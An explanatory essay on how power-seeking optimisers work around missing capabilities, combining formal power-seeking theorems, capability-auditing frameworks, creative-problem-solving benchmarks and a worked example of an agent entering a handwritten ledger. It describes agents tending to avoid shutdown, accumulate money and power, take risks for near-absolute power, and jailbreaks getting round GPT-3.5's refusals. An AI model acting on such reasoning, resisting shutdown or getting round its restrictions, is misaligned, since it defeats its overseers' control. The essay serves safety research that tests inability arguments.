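# How power-seeking optimisers find substitute strategies when a needed capability is missing

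## What it means for a goal-directed system to lack a capability

An optimiser, or goal-directed system, chooses its actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. If its best plan requires something it cannot do, it may reach the same outcome in another way. These substitutes interest AI safety researchers because people often rely on inability arguments, which infer that a system is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause harm. For example, people may reason that a program that cannot reach the internet cannot copy itself to another machine. Such arguments can fail because the harm may be possible without that capability.

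### Optimisers and their options

A chess program is a simple example of the pattern. It generates possible moves from the current position, the replies to those moves and the moves after that, scores each resulting position, and plays the move with the best prospects. Similarly, a delivery planner with a map, a van and a list of parcels compares sequences of drives and stops and chooses one that delivers every parcel on time.

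*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) strictly defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search; the person who designed it was the optimiser. Neural networks that classify images are generally not optimisers either, since training has tuned them to make few errors but they do not themselves search for anything. On this definition, behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is an optimiser. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a broader definition in a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which counts any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish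 it, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Both definitions include the delivery planner and exclude a van that follows a fixed list of turns. When a bridge on its route closes, the van stops there. The planner compares routes by where they lead, so it can look for another way across the river.

A route is one way of reaching the goal, made up of steps that each need certain capabilities. The option space is all the plans open to the system, including plans that nobody has thought of, not even its designers. A chess program's option space is vast, but it contains only sequences of legal moves. The delivery planner's option space depends on what its owners have connected it to. If it can send messages and make payments as well as steer a van, its plans may involve couriers, neighbours and postponed appointments.

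Decision theorists draw such a space as a tree. In the trees that the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the agent picks a branch at each choice node, a random event picks one at each chance node, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice node. The tree and the strategy together determine each outcome's probability, and Tarsney calls this probability distribution a lottery. He writes L(t) for the set of all lotteries an agent can obtain from a tree t. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how well it serves the agent's goals, and the agent follows the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

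Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In Tarsney's simplest formal definition, position A gives at least as much power as position B if A offers every lottery that B offers, and strictly more if A also offers others.

### Skill, tools and reliability

A capability is something the system can reliably do, whether through skill, knowledge, tools or access. The definition is broad because a missing password can stop a plan as surely as a missing skill. Research on automated planning represents the same idea with preconditions. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) describes a robot that can move a vehicle only if it has charge and is at the journey's starting point. The paper's method finds such conditions by experiment. It has the robot attempt the move without charge, and the failure rules out any model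 of the robot in which charge makes no difference.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish between a system's absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any tools and opportunities. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the tools and opportunities it has. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it lacks the contextual capability until someone loads it onto a computer. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and anything the system could do with tools it is in a position to obtain. In their example, a language model cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself, but the capability is reachable because the model can browse the web and open a calculator page.

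Using a calculator is a simple example of a substitute strategy, which reaches the same goal without the missing capability or gets that capability's effect by other means. It also complicates any flat statement that a system "cannot add". Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model may have no skill at attacking computer networks on its own but some skill when its prompt includes the documentation of an attack program. A claim of inability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which system it concerns and what that system has available.

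"Reliably" is the harder word in the definition. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of a model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first, it solves nine of them every time and the tenth never. If it later solves only six, though still every time, it has lost three capabilities. If it instead solves all nine on some attempts but none of them on all four, it can still do everything it could before, but not reliably. A planner would treat these two losses differently. Losing a capability removes a route to the goal, but the planner can still use an unreliable capability, with a lower chance of success, and can try again where failure does little harm.

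It is hard to tell from tests whether a system lacks a capability or has one that rarely works. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as beyond a model when the chance of a correct answer is negligible, and as feasible when that chance is above zero by some margin. But 128 failures in a row show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance is below about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. A one per cent chance per attempt would be enough for a system that can make thousands of attempts and recognise the one that worked.

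### Four kinds of lack

In the simplest case, the system never had the skill. A chess program that was never trained to recognise faces will not learn to do so by searching through chess positions. In other cases the system had the skill and its developers removed it, for instance through further training that makes a language model forget how to prepare a poison. If the removal works, the system cannot follow a plan that needs the skill, just as if it had never learned it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given removal works or only makes the skill harder to bring out.

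A system can also have the skill for a task but lack the necessary tool or access. For example, a program may have the skills to browse the web but no internet connection. This kind of lack can end as soon as someone provides the tool or access, without any change to the system itself. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors review any decision to widen a system's "affordances", their word for the resources and opportunities available to it.

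Finally, people may forbid or penalise the use of a capability. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, usually refused requests for harmful text, but users who "jailbroke" it, by finding prompts that got round the refusals, showed that it could write such text. Sharkey and colleagues class this as propensity, a system's tendency to show one behaviour over another, and they are right that, strictly speaking, no capability is missing. This case still belongs with the other kinds because in each of them an observer sees that the system does not show the behaviour.

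In the decision tree, a skill never learned, a skill removed and a missing tool all take plans out of the option space. A penalty leaves L(t) unchanged and lowers the value the planner gives to plans that use the forbidden capability, so a forbidden plan can still rank highest if its advantage is large enough. Whether a prohibition removes a capability therefore depends on how it works, not on what people call it. A rule against driving at night takes away the planner's access to the van if it is enforced by locking the garage, but the night drive remains an option if the rule only deducts from the planner's score.

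A penalty of this sort therefore does not reduce a system's power in Tarsney's simplest sense, while losing a capability can reduce it considerably. But the loss may not reduce it at all, because L(t) is a set of results and does not include the methods used to reach them. If another strategy yields exactly the same lottery, the set does not change. More often, the replacement will be slower, more expensive or riskier, and the system will end up somewhere between its old position and complete failure.

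A planner chooses actions by the results it expects, so its estimate of its own abilities matters as well as the abilities themselves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that training may reward accurate self-assessment, because a system that can judge what it is able to do can better judge which course of action will succeed. A planner that overrates its abilities starts plans it cannot finish, and one that underrates them may look for a substitute it does not need.

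### Instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. Money can buy chess books and tutoring, so the robot acquires the instrumental goal of getting money.

The instrumental convergence thesis generalises from such cases. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the usual statement of the thesis, which is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many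 intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of the thesis about power.

Bostrom had reservations about the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He observed that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, "goal" and "pursue" here describe how a system ranks its plans and imply nothing about feelings.

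### The ledger

Suppose an agent is a program that can browse the web, send messages, run code and spend from a budget, and it must enter a handwritten ledger into a database. The agent cannot read handwriting, so it cannot follow the obvious plan of reading the pages and typing in the entries.

Any of the four kinds of lack could explain why the agent does not read the archive's handwritten pages. Its developers may never have trained it to read handwriting, or they may have removed the skill. It may read handwriting well but lack the scans because the archive has not released them. Or it may have both the skill and the scans, but its instructions forbid it to read these pages because they contain private names. The simplest case is the first, in which the agent never learned to read handwriting.

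An agent that needs information from a ledger but cannot read its old handwriting could pay a transcriber, train a reading program on transcribed samples of old handwriting, look for a printed copy, or ask the archivist whether a typed index exists. Each route replaces the missing skill with another requirement, such as a budget, computing time, a library catalogue or the archivist's help. Training a program gives the agent a reader of its own, hiring a transcriber gives it temporary use of someone else's skill, and finding a printed copy removes the need to read handwriting. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, reading the ledger is outside the agent's contextual capabilities but may well be among its reachable ones.

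The central claim about substitutes is that a missing capability need not prevent the outcome. An agent that cannot read handwriting may still get the ledger into the database, though it could fail if the archive holds the only copy, the budget is too small, or the handwriting is so odd that the archivist gave up on it. A capability or input that every workable route needs is a bottleneck, and a planner without it fails however well it plans.

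A system's option space can also rule out substitutes. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes this argument against Omohundro's claim that a chess robot might break into computers or rob banks for the sake of its game. The post argues that a chess program has a goal only relative to the search space its designers defined, so more computing power will never lead it to a tactic outside chess. It accepts that a program whose options did extend beyond the game could be expected to find such tactics. The remaining dispute is mostly about which actions a given system has. A chess engine can only make chess moves, while the ledger agent has a browser, a budget and an email account.

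The claim also does not assume that every AI system in use today plans this way. Ngo and colleagues describe a system as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. PlaNet, a learning agent from 2018, is built to do this. It generates many sequences of actions, uses a learned model to predict where each would lead, estimates the reward along the way, and refines its choice. Ngo and colleagues left open whether, and how much, networks without such machinery plan implicitly, though they cite experiments in which some of the ingredients appeared. In June 2025 Tarsney judged language models not particularly agentic on their own, but noted that other software can turn them into agents. A user states an objective, the model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and reports back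 what happened. An agent of this kind might write to the archivist because it compared the available routes, or because its training text contains many examples of people writing to archivists. If the archivist does not answer, an agent that compared routes can try another, but one that repeated a familiar move may have nothing further to try.

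## How a planner works around a missing capability

An agent that can compare routes can find detours through ordinary planning, without any special talent for improvisation. Means-ends analysis, one of the oldest planning methods, is a clear example. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised it in 1957, and it led to the General Problem Solver, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw to handle many kinds of problem by a single method.

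### Means-ends analysis

The program starts with descriptions of the present state and the goal, and lists the differences between them. It then looks for an action that would reduce one of those differences. Every action has preconditions and effects. If the preconditions hold, the program adds the action to its plan and compares again. If a precondition fails, meeting it becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same procedure to that subgoal. When it finds no way to meet a subgoal, it goes back to the last point where it could have chosen a different action.

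Suppose the ledger agent works like this. The entries exist only as ink on paper, and this is the difference it must remove. It could do so by reading the pages and typing them in, but it cannot read old handwriting, so being able to read it becomes a subgoal. The agent could achieve this by training a reading program, which requires computing time and some transcribed samples. If a library publishes such samples, the agent downloads them, trains the program and resumes its original plan. If there are none, it reconsiders its first choice and looks for another way to turn the ink into text, such as sending the scans to a transcriber.

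The program doesn't need an instruction to be resourceful to find either workaround. It treats "cannot read handwriting" the same way as "has not downloaded the scans", as a difference to reduce. A designer who wanted the program to give up when its first plan failed would have to add a rule for that.

### What a lack costs

Means-ends analysis looks for a plan that works, while the agents in Tarsney's decision trees look for the best one. For them, the cost of lacking a capability c is the gap between the best plan overall and the best plan that does without it:

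L(c) = V(all plans) − V(plans not needing c)

Here V is the value of the best plan in a set. L(c) is a single number, unlike Tarsney's L(t), which is a set of lotteries.

Suppose success with the ledger is worth 100 to the agent, and failure is worth nothing. A route's net value is its chance of success times 100, minus the value of what the agent gives up to take it. The figures below are invented.

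| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the pages directly | 0.95 | 5 | 90 |
| Pay a transcriber | 0.90 | 20 | 70 |
| Ask the archivist for a typed index | 0.60 | 2 | 58 |
| Train a reading program | 0.80 | 30 | 50 |
| Find a printed copy | 0.50 | 5 | 45 |

If the agent can't read, it pays a transcriber, and the highest value it can achieve falls from 90 to 70, a loss of 20. Someone relying on an inability argument would have predicted a loss of 90, which is correct only if reading is a bottleneck.

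For someone who cares about the outcome and not the agent's expenses, the relevant column is the chance that the ledger ends up in the database, which falls from 95 to 90 per cent. Most of the agent's loss of 20 comes from the transcriber's higher price.

L(c), the amount by which the agent's best plan gets worse without capability c, cannot be negative, because removing plans cannot improve the best one. It is zero for any capability the best plan does not use. Losing one capability can change which plan is best, so a budget matters more to this agent once it cannot read. For the same reason, the effect of losing several capabilities is not simply the sum of the effects of losing each one. A delivery planner with two bridges over a river loses a few minutes if one closes, but may be unable to deliver at all if both do.

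The table also applies only to an agent that gets one attempt. Suppose it may make two, that a failed request to the archivist does no harm, and that the failure doesn't change the other routes' chances of success. An agent that can read should then ask for the index first and read the pages if there is none, which is worth 58 + 0.4 × 90 = 94. An agent that cannot read should ask first and then pay, which is worth 58 + 0.4 × 70 = 86. Being unable to read now lowers the expected value by 8 instead of 20, because an agent that can read does so only when its first attempt fails.

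### MacGyver problems

All of this assumes that the agent can already consider the substitute plan. In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) studied cases where it cannot. They distinguish an agent's world, which is everything it could perceive and do with its sensors and limbs, from its subdomain, the part of that world it currently knows about. A MacGyver problem is a goal the agent could reach in its world but not by using only its subdomain. It is named after a 1980s television hero who escaped from danger with paper clips and rubber bands.

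The smallest example has a robot arm, a block and a towel. The robot knows how to reach for an object, grasp it, lift it, carry it and release it. If someone asks the robot to move the block without touching it, the robot has no plan, because it cannot lift what it has not grasped. It needs to learn that laying the towel over the block covers the block, and that it can push objects as well as lift them. Once its model includes both facts, the task is an ordinary planning problem, and the robot covers the block with the towel and pushes both along.

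In another example, the robot must tighten a screw, but the screwdriver is missing. The robot's model allows only tools designed for screws in the tightening action. If the robot relaxes that condition to allow any object, it can try a coin. If the screw sits in a recess too deep for the coin alone, the robot can grip the coin with pliers. Until its model includes the coin, the robot overestimates L(screwdriver) and mistakes a replaceable tool for a bottleneck.

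Sarathy and Scheutz proved that a program can always decide whether a problem is of this kind, because the number of states is finite and a brute-force search will eventually finish. They also proved that this decision problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A practical agent will therefore rarely know whether it faces a MacGyver problem or an impossible one. It has to extend its model by observing, taking advice or examining itself, and then check whether it can find a plan. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a 2022 survey, distinguishes extensions that put an existing object to a new use, such as hammering with a pan, from those that build a new object, such as a hammer made from a rock and a stick.

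*A²-VLA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that carries out this kind of extension by experiment. People first steer the robot through a task with a few familiar tools. When the robot receives an unfamiliar tool, an AI agent rebuilds the scene in simulation, guesses which part of the tool could do the task, and tests the guess there. When the task was to hook a keyring, one part failed to enter the ring and another let the ring slide off during the lift, but a flat part near the tip, held almost level, kept it on. Across three tasks, motions the system adapted to unseen tools succeeded in 86.1 per cent of simulated trials on average. On real robots, the method raised the success rate by 30.7 percentage points over the same control model without it.

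### How language models do on such problems

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can solve everyday problems by using objects in unusual ways. Of its 1,683 problems, 377 have no solution. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave an efficient solution to 18.9 per cent of the solvable problems and an unworkable one to 37.5 per cent. Although language models have read a great deal about objects such as coins, towels and pliers, GPT-4 often misjudged what an object can do, for instance by proposing to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks. It also tended to offer solutions to the unsolvable problems.

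Newer models still score poorly on more exacting tests. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) created about 14,000 household tasks for *CreativityBench* by choosing an unusual use for an object and then inventing a situation that calls for it. The model receives a description of every object present and must name the right object and the part of it to use. On average, ten models, the newest being GPT-5.2, picked the right object 51 per cent of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19 per cent of the time. On this combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 18 per cent and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 26 per cent.

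These scores understate how often a model would reach its goal. Each task has one approved answer, which GPT-5.2 helped to select, but a planner needs only a route that works. GPT-5.2 chose a different object in nearly half of the tasks, and another model rated these rejected answers 4.3 out of 5 on average for feasibility. The judging model almost always preferred the approved answer, though it had seen the written case for that answer.

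Poor exploration is a more serious weakness for a would-be planner. When the models had to request the descriptions of objects one at a time, every model did worse, and GPT-5.2 answered after 2.6 turns on average. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), by the same group, reports a similar habit in a version of the test that uses pictures. GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects on average before choosing, and it found the approved object and part in 19 per cent of tasks. The best model without special training reached 24 per cent. Training on 868 separate tasks raised a small Qwen model from 15.6 to 41.7 per cent, and the trained model needed a third as many turns. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in how models search and weigh what they see, which training can change.

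*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models build a useful tool when nobody suggests it. In the game, a model must open between nine and eleven locked doors with a limited number of actions. Examining a door yields a random key, possibly a duplicate, and a shard of some type. The model can keep examining doors until it has all the keys, or it can combine the one right pair of shard types into a machine that produces the key for any door. The objects have random letters for names, so the model cannot recall a recipe from its training text.

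The chance of success is S = C × R × E + G, where C is the chance that the model collects the right shards, R the chance that it then builds the machine, E the chance that it wins once it has built it, and G the chance that it wins without building. C and E generally rose with model size, but R fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models still tended to win more often overall, and in some versions of the game patient collecting is the better choice, so a low R is not always a mistake. But a more capable model may overlook a shortcut that a weaker one takes.

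Agents that can run code and see the result already build tools routinely. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, wrote at least one program file for itself in 84.8 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2, a test of computer use. In one task, it had to find medical records in a folder of images, and it wrote a tool that merged all the images into one picture so that it could read them together. It could have opened each image in turn, so this is better evidence of tool-building for convenience than of tool-building from necessity. But an agent uses the same skill when it writes a program to replace a procedure it cannot carry out.

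### A robot that loses a leg

The clearest physical demonstration of substitution comes from *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged a six-legged walking robot in several ways and let it find a new gait. The robot had no sensors to diagnose the damage and no contingency plans.

Most of the search took place before the damage. A gait for this robot has 36 adjustable parameters, far too many to explore by walking. The researchers therefore described each gait by six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. A program then simulated millions of gaits and kept the fastest for each combination of these numbers. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

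When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it, and measures its speed with an onboard camera. It then corrects the predictions for that gait and similar ones. For example, if a gait that relies heavily on the middle left leg fails, the predicted speeds of similar gaits drop too, so a single trial can rule out many gaits. In choosing what to try next, the robot balances testing gaits with high predicted speeds against testing gaits whose predictions are still uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

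Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait that was not adjusted for the damage. The table gives median speeds for the gaits the robot found.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
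| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Losing a leg slows the robot by more than four fifths if it keeps its standard gait, but by about a third if it can choose freely among gaits. Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. The researchers also disabled the joints of a robotic arm in 14 different ways and had it drop a ball into a bin. The arm usually found a working motion in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

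### Where the mechanism fails

The walking robot could choose only among gaits on its map. If it could have moved only by rolling or by pushing itself along with a stick, it would not have discovered this however many trials it ran. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that a related method relies on some of the intact robot's good behaviours still working after the damage, which is mainly true of complex robots such as humanoids and many-legged robots. A cart with two driven wheels has few options left when one of them stops. Language models can fail in a similar way when they never inspect the useful object in the room.

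A planner's model can also contain a substitute that takes too much computation to find, since the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. Cully and colleagues ran a standard trial-and-error search directly on the 36 gait parameters, without the map, and found no working gait. *iAm.md* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol that had to write a program to make a simulated one-armed robot pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa. With a stored description of the robot, the agent produced a working program in about 50 minutes. Without it, the agent used its full 110 minutes and more than twice as much text, but never achieved a verified grasp. The robot was physically capable of the task in both cases.

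Trial and error also requires that failed trials do little harm. A walking robot can try eight bad gaits safely, but an aircraft that has lost part of a wing could crash on its first bad attempt. The ledger agent can write to a second archivist if the first does not reply, but it cannot take back pages of private names once it has sent them to the wrong transcriber. A planner can count such harm against a trial, and it may then find that no trial is worth making. Simulated trials avoid the danger as far as the simulator is accurate, so Zhou and colleagues' system tests its guesses in simulation before the real robot moves.

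### Planned and learned detours

A detour may also be a habit learned in training. *EscapeBench*, a 2024 test built on escape-room games, attributes language agents' lack of creativity with tools to training in which they mostly memorise which tool goes with which task. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that the skills of robot control models depend on the interactions in their training data. The evidence on language models is mixed. In *CreativityBench*, the models did better on common ways of repurposing an object than on rare ones, as one would expect if they were recalling examples, but that advantage disappeared in the version with pictures.

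The walking robot falls between the two. A program found its gaits in advance, but nobody had worked out which one to use with a missing leg, so the robot chose one itself by measuring results.

Changing the circumstances can help distinguish planning from habit. Suppose the ledger agent pays a transcriber, and the price then rises from 20 to 40. Paying is now worth 50 and asking the archivist is still worth 58, so a planner that knows both figures switches to asking. An agent that has merely learned to hire transcribers keeps hiring them. A single switch is not conclusive, since training may also have taught the agent to avoid high prices, so less familiar changes make a better test. A learned detour will usually have precedents in the training data, but a planned one can appear for the first time when the capability goes missing, so past behaviour may not reveal it.

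## Why workarounds tend to need money, information and other forms of power

Without a budget, the ledger agent cannot pay a transcriber or buy the computing time to train a reading program. If it can read old handwriting, it loses nothing, because its best option is still to read the pages itself, which is worth 90. If it cannot, its best option drops from paying a transcriber, worth 70, to asking the archivist for a typed index, worth 58, so the budget is worth 12 to it.

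Information also becomes more valuable when a capability is missing. Suppose the agent could find out, without reducing its payoff, whether the archivist has an index. If there is one (a chance of 0.6), asking is sure to work and is worth 98. Otherwise, the agent takes its next best route. An agent that can read then expects 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 90 = 94.8, which is 4.8 more than it gets by simply reading the pages. An agent that cannot read expects 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 70 = 86.8, a gain of 16.8, which is larger because its fallback is worse.

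These figures describe one invented case and do not establish a general law. A missing capability raises the value of resources that can replace it, but lowers the value of those that only work together with it. For example, a dictionary of old scribal abbreviations might raise a reader's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.98, which makes it worth 3, but it is useless to an agent that cannot make out the letters.

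Money is often useful because it can replace many different skills. An agent that cannot read handwriting can hire a transcriber, one that cannot drive can hire a courier, and one that knows no tax law can hire an accountant. A courier can't do the agent's taxes, but the same money could pay for either service. Someone who doesn't know which skill an agent will lack can therefore still guess that money will help. Researchers have tried to prove a related claim, that power helps with most goals, but their theorems consider differences in agents' goals rather than in their skills.

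### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known proofs. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each action leading to each state. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns a number to every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises the total discounted reward.

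The main example is a small map. From the start, the agent can shut down, go left or go right, and it can never return. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. The left side has two rooms, but the agent can stay only in the lower one because the upper one always leads back down. The right side also has two rooms, and the agent can stay in either.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

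POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy earns from that state, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent in the lower right-hand room can stay in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent in the lower left-hand room has a POWER between these, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because it can collect the upper room's reward only every other step.

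These values depend on which reward functions go into the average. If every function in the average rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a claim about "most" reward functions, which they define by shuffling a function's rewards among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

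*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example in which Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is worth 10 in two of them and a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so staying alive is the best choice in twice as many cases as dying.

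The theorem about options generalises this count. Suppose the futures open after one action contain a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent cannot reach either set of futures in some other way. Then the first action tends to lead to at least as much POWER and tends to be optimal, at every discount rate. On the map, swapping the left-hand rooms with the right-hand ones turns every path on the left into a path on the right. The right also has a path with no counterpart on the left, which is to stay in the upper room, so going right tends to be optimal over going left. A further theorem implies that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown when there are several other places to settle.

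Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't mention money, but it applies to a budget to the extent that having one makes more futures possible without ruling any out. They only conjecture that agents which value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones will tend to accumulate resources.

A move that leads to more POWER is not always a good one, either. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, but when rewards are random, north is optimal only a third of the time. A state can be better on average over all goals and still be the worse choice for most of them. The ledger agent would make this mistake if it first set out to earn enough money to pay for anything, when it could have got the index by messaging the archivist.

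Turner and colleagues also consider agents that cannot find the optimal policy, which is the case closest to a missing skill. A person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say she has the power to win the lottery. In their example, a left-hand state leads to two destinations, both easy to find. A right-hand state leads to three, but two of those require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that knew where every action led would have more power on the right, but one that had to learn by trying would almost certainly find only one destination there, so it has more power on the left. Similarly, an archive of handwritten volumes gives a reader thousands of options and the ledger agent almost none, but both can spend money.

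Real agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the results need only "retargetable" decisions, meaning that changing an agent's settings, such as the values it gives to outcomes, can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In Pac-Man, if every setting that leads to death has n distinct relabelled versions that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. Even a crude rule that takes a number from one to six and lets Pac-Man die only on a one meets this condition. A rule that always picks death does not, because no setting changes its choice. For the same reason, the theorem would not cover an agent that hires transcribers out of habit, whatever its goal.

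### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney points out that these proofs assume goals take the form of a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step. His own decision trees allow any utility function over final outcomes. He asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose, where "randomly generated" means that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

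He then compares positions by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that each offers. He proves a different result for each of four ways position A can offer more than position B.

| What A offers compared with B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery B offers, and others | More likely to choose A |
| A range that extends beyond B's in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
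| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others | At least as likely to choose A |
| A range that extends beyond a relabelled copy of B's in every direction | More likely to choose A |

In the first result, A is never worse than B because the agent can do anything in A that it could do in B, and for some goals one of A's extra lotteries is better. The second result is stronger because every agent gains. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent without money can give its favourite a 50 per cent chance and each of the others 25 per cent. Money lets it raise the favourite's chance to 80 per cent and cut the others to 10 per cent each, so it does better whichever outcome it prefers. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's range in this way, though he concedes that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that a resource helps with every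 possible end.

He makes a similar case for information and survival. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. An agent that stands to gain from a stronger position will also accept a small enough loss or risk to reach it.

Another of Tarsney's examples shows why relabelling weakens the conclusion. One branch gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second branch offers more choice, but an agent takes it only if it prefers the second outcome to the first. If the agent's goals are random, it is equally likely to take either branch.

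In practice, most choices involve trade-offs, so one position seldom offers everything that another does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could fill this gap if it also had to predict what agents with random goals will choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
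- In position B, the agent can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have 1/6 each.

Whether A or B gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one gets a utility of 1 in A and 5/6 in B, while an agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. Buying insurance gives the kind of power found in A, and staking everything on one ambitious project gives the kind found in B.

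Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. For the ledger agent, absolute power would be worth 100, because the entries would be sure to reach the database at no cost. Suppose a gamble offers this power but carries some risk of total failure, which is worth nothing. An agent that cannot read will accept more risk than one that can, because it has less to lose. An agent that can read already expects 90, so it accepts the gamble only if the risk is below 10 per cent. One that cannot read expects 70 and accepts a risk of up to 30 per cent, or up to 42 per cent if it has no budget.

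An agent too weak to read a ledger is unlikely to be offered such a gamble. Tarsney also notes that in a world of many strong parties, like today's, even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and trying to get it is dangerous and takes a lot of resources. He thinks his results may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in that world.

### Whether a useful resource is worth pursuing

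An agent may not seek money or power even when they would help it reach a goal, because it may care about other things too. Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes "goal realization", the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals, from "goal pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument that such agents will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment needs a still stronger claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit", which holds that agents would seek these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity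 if they succeeded.

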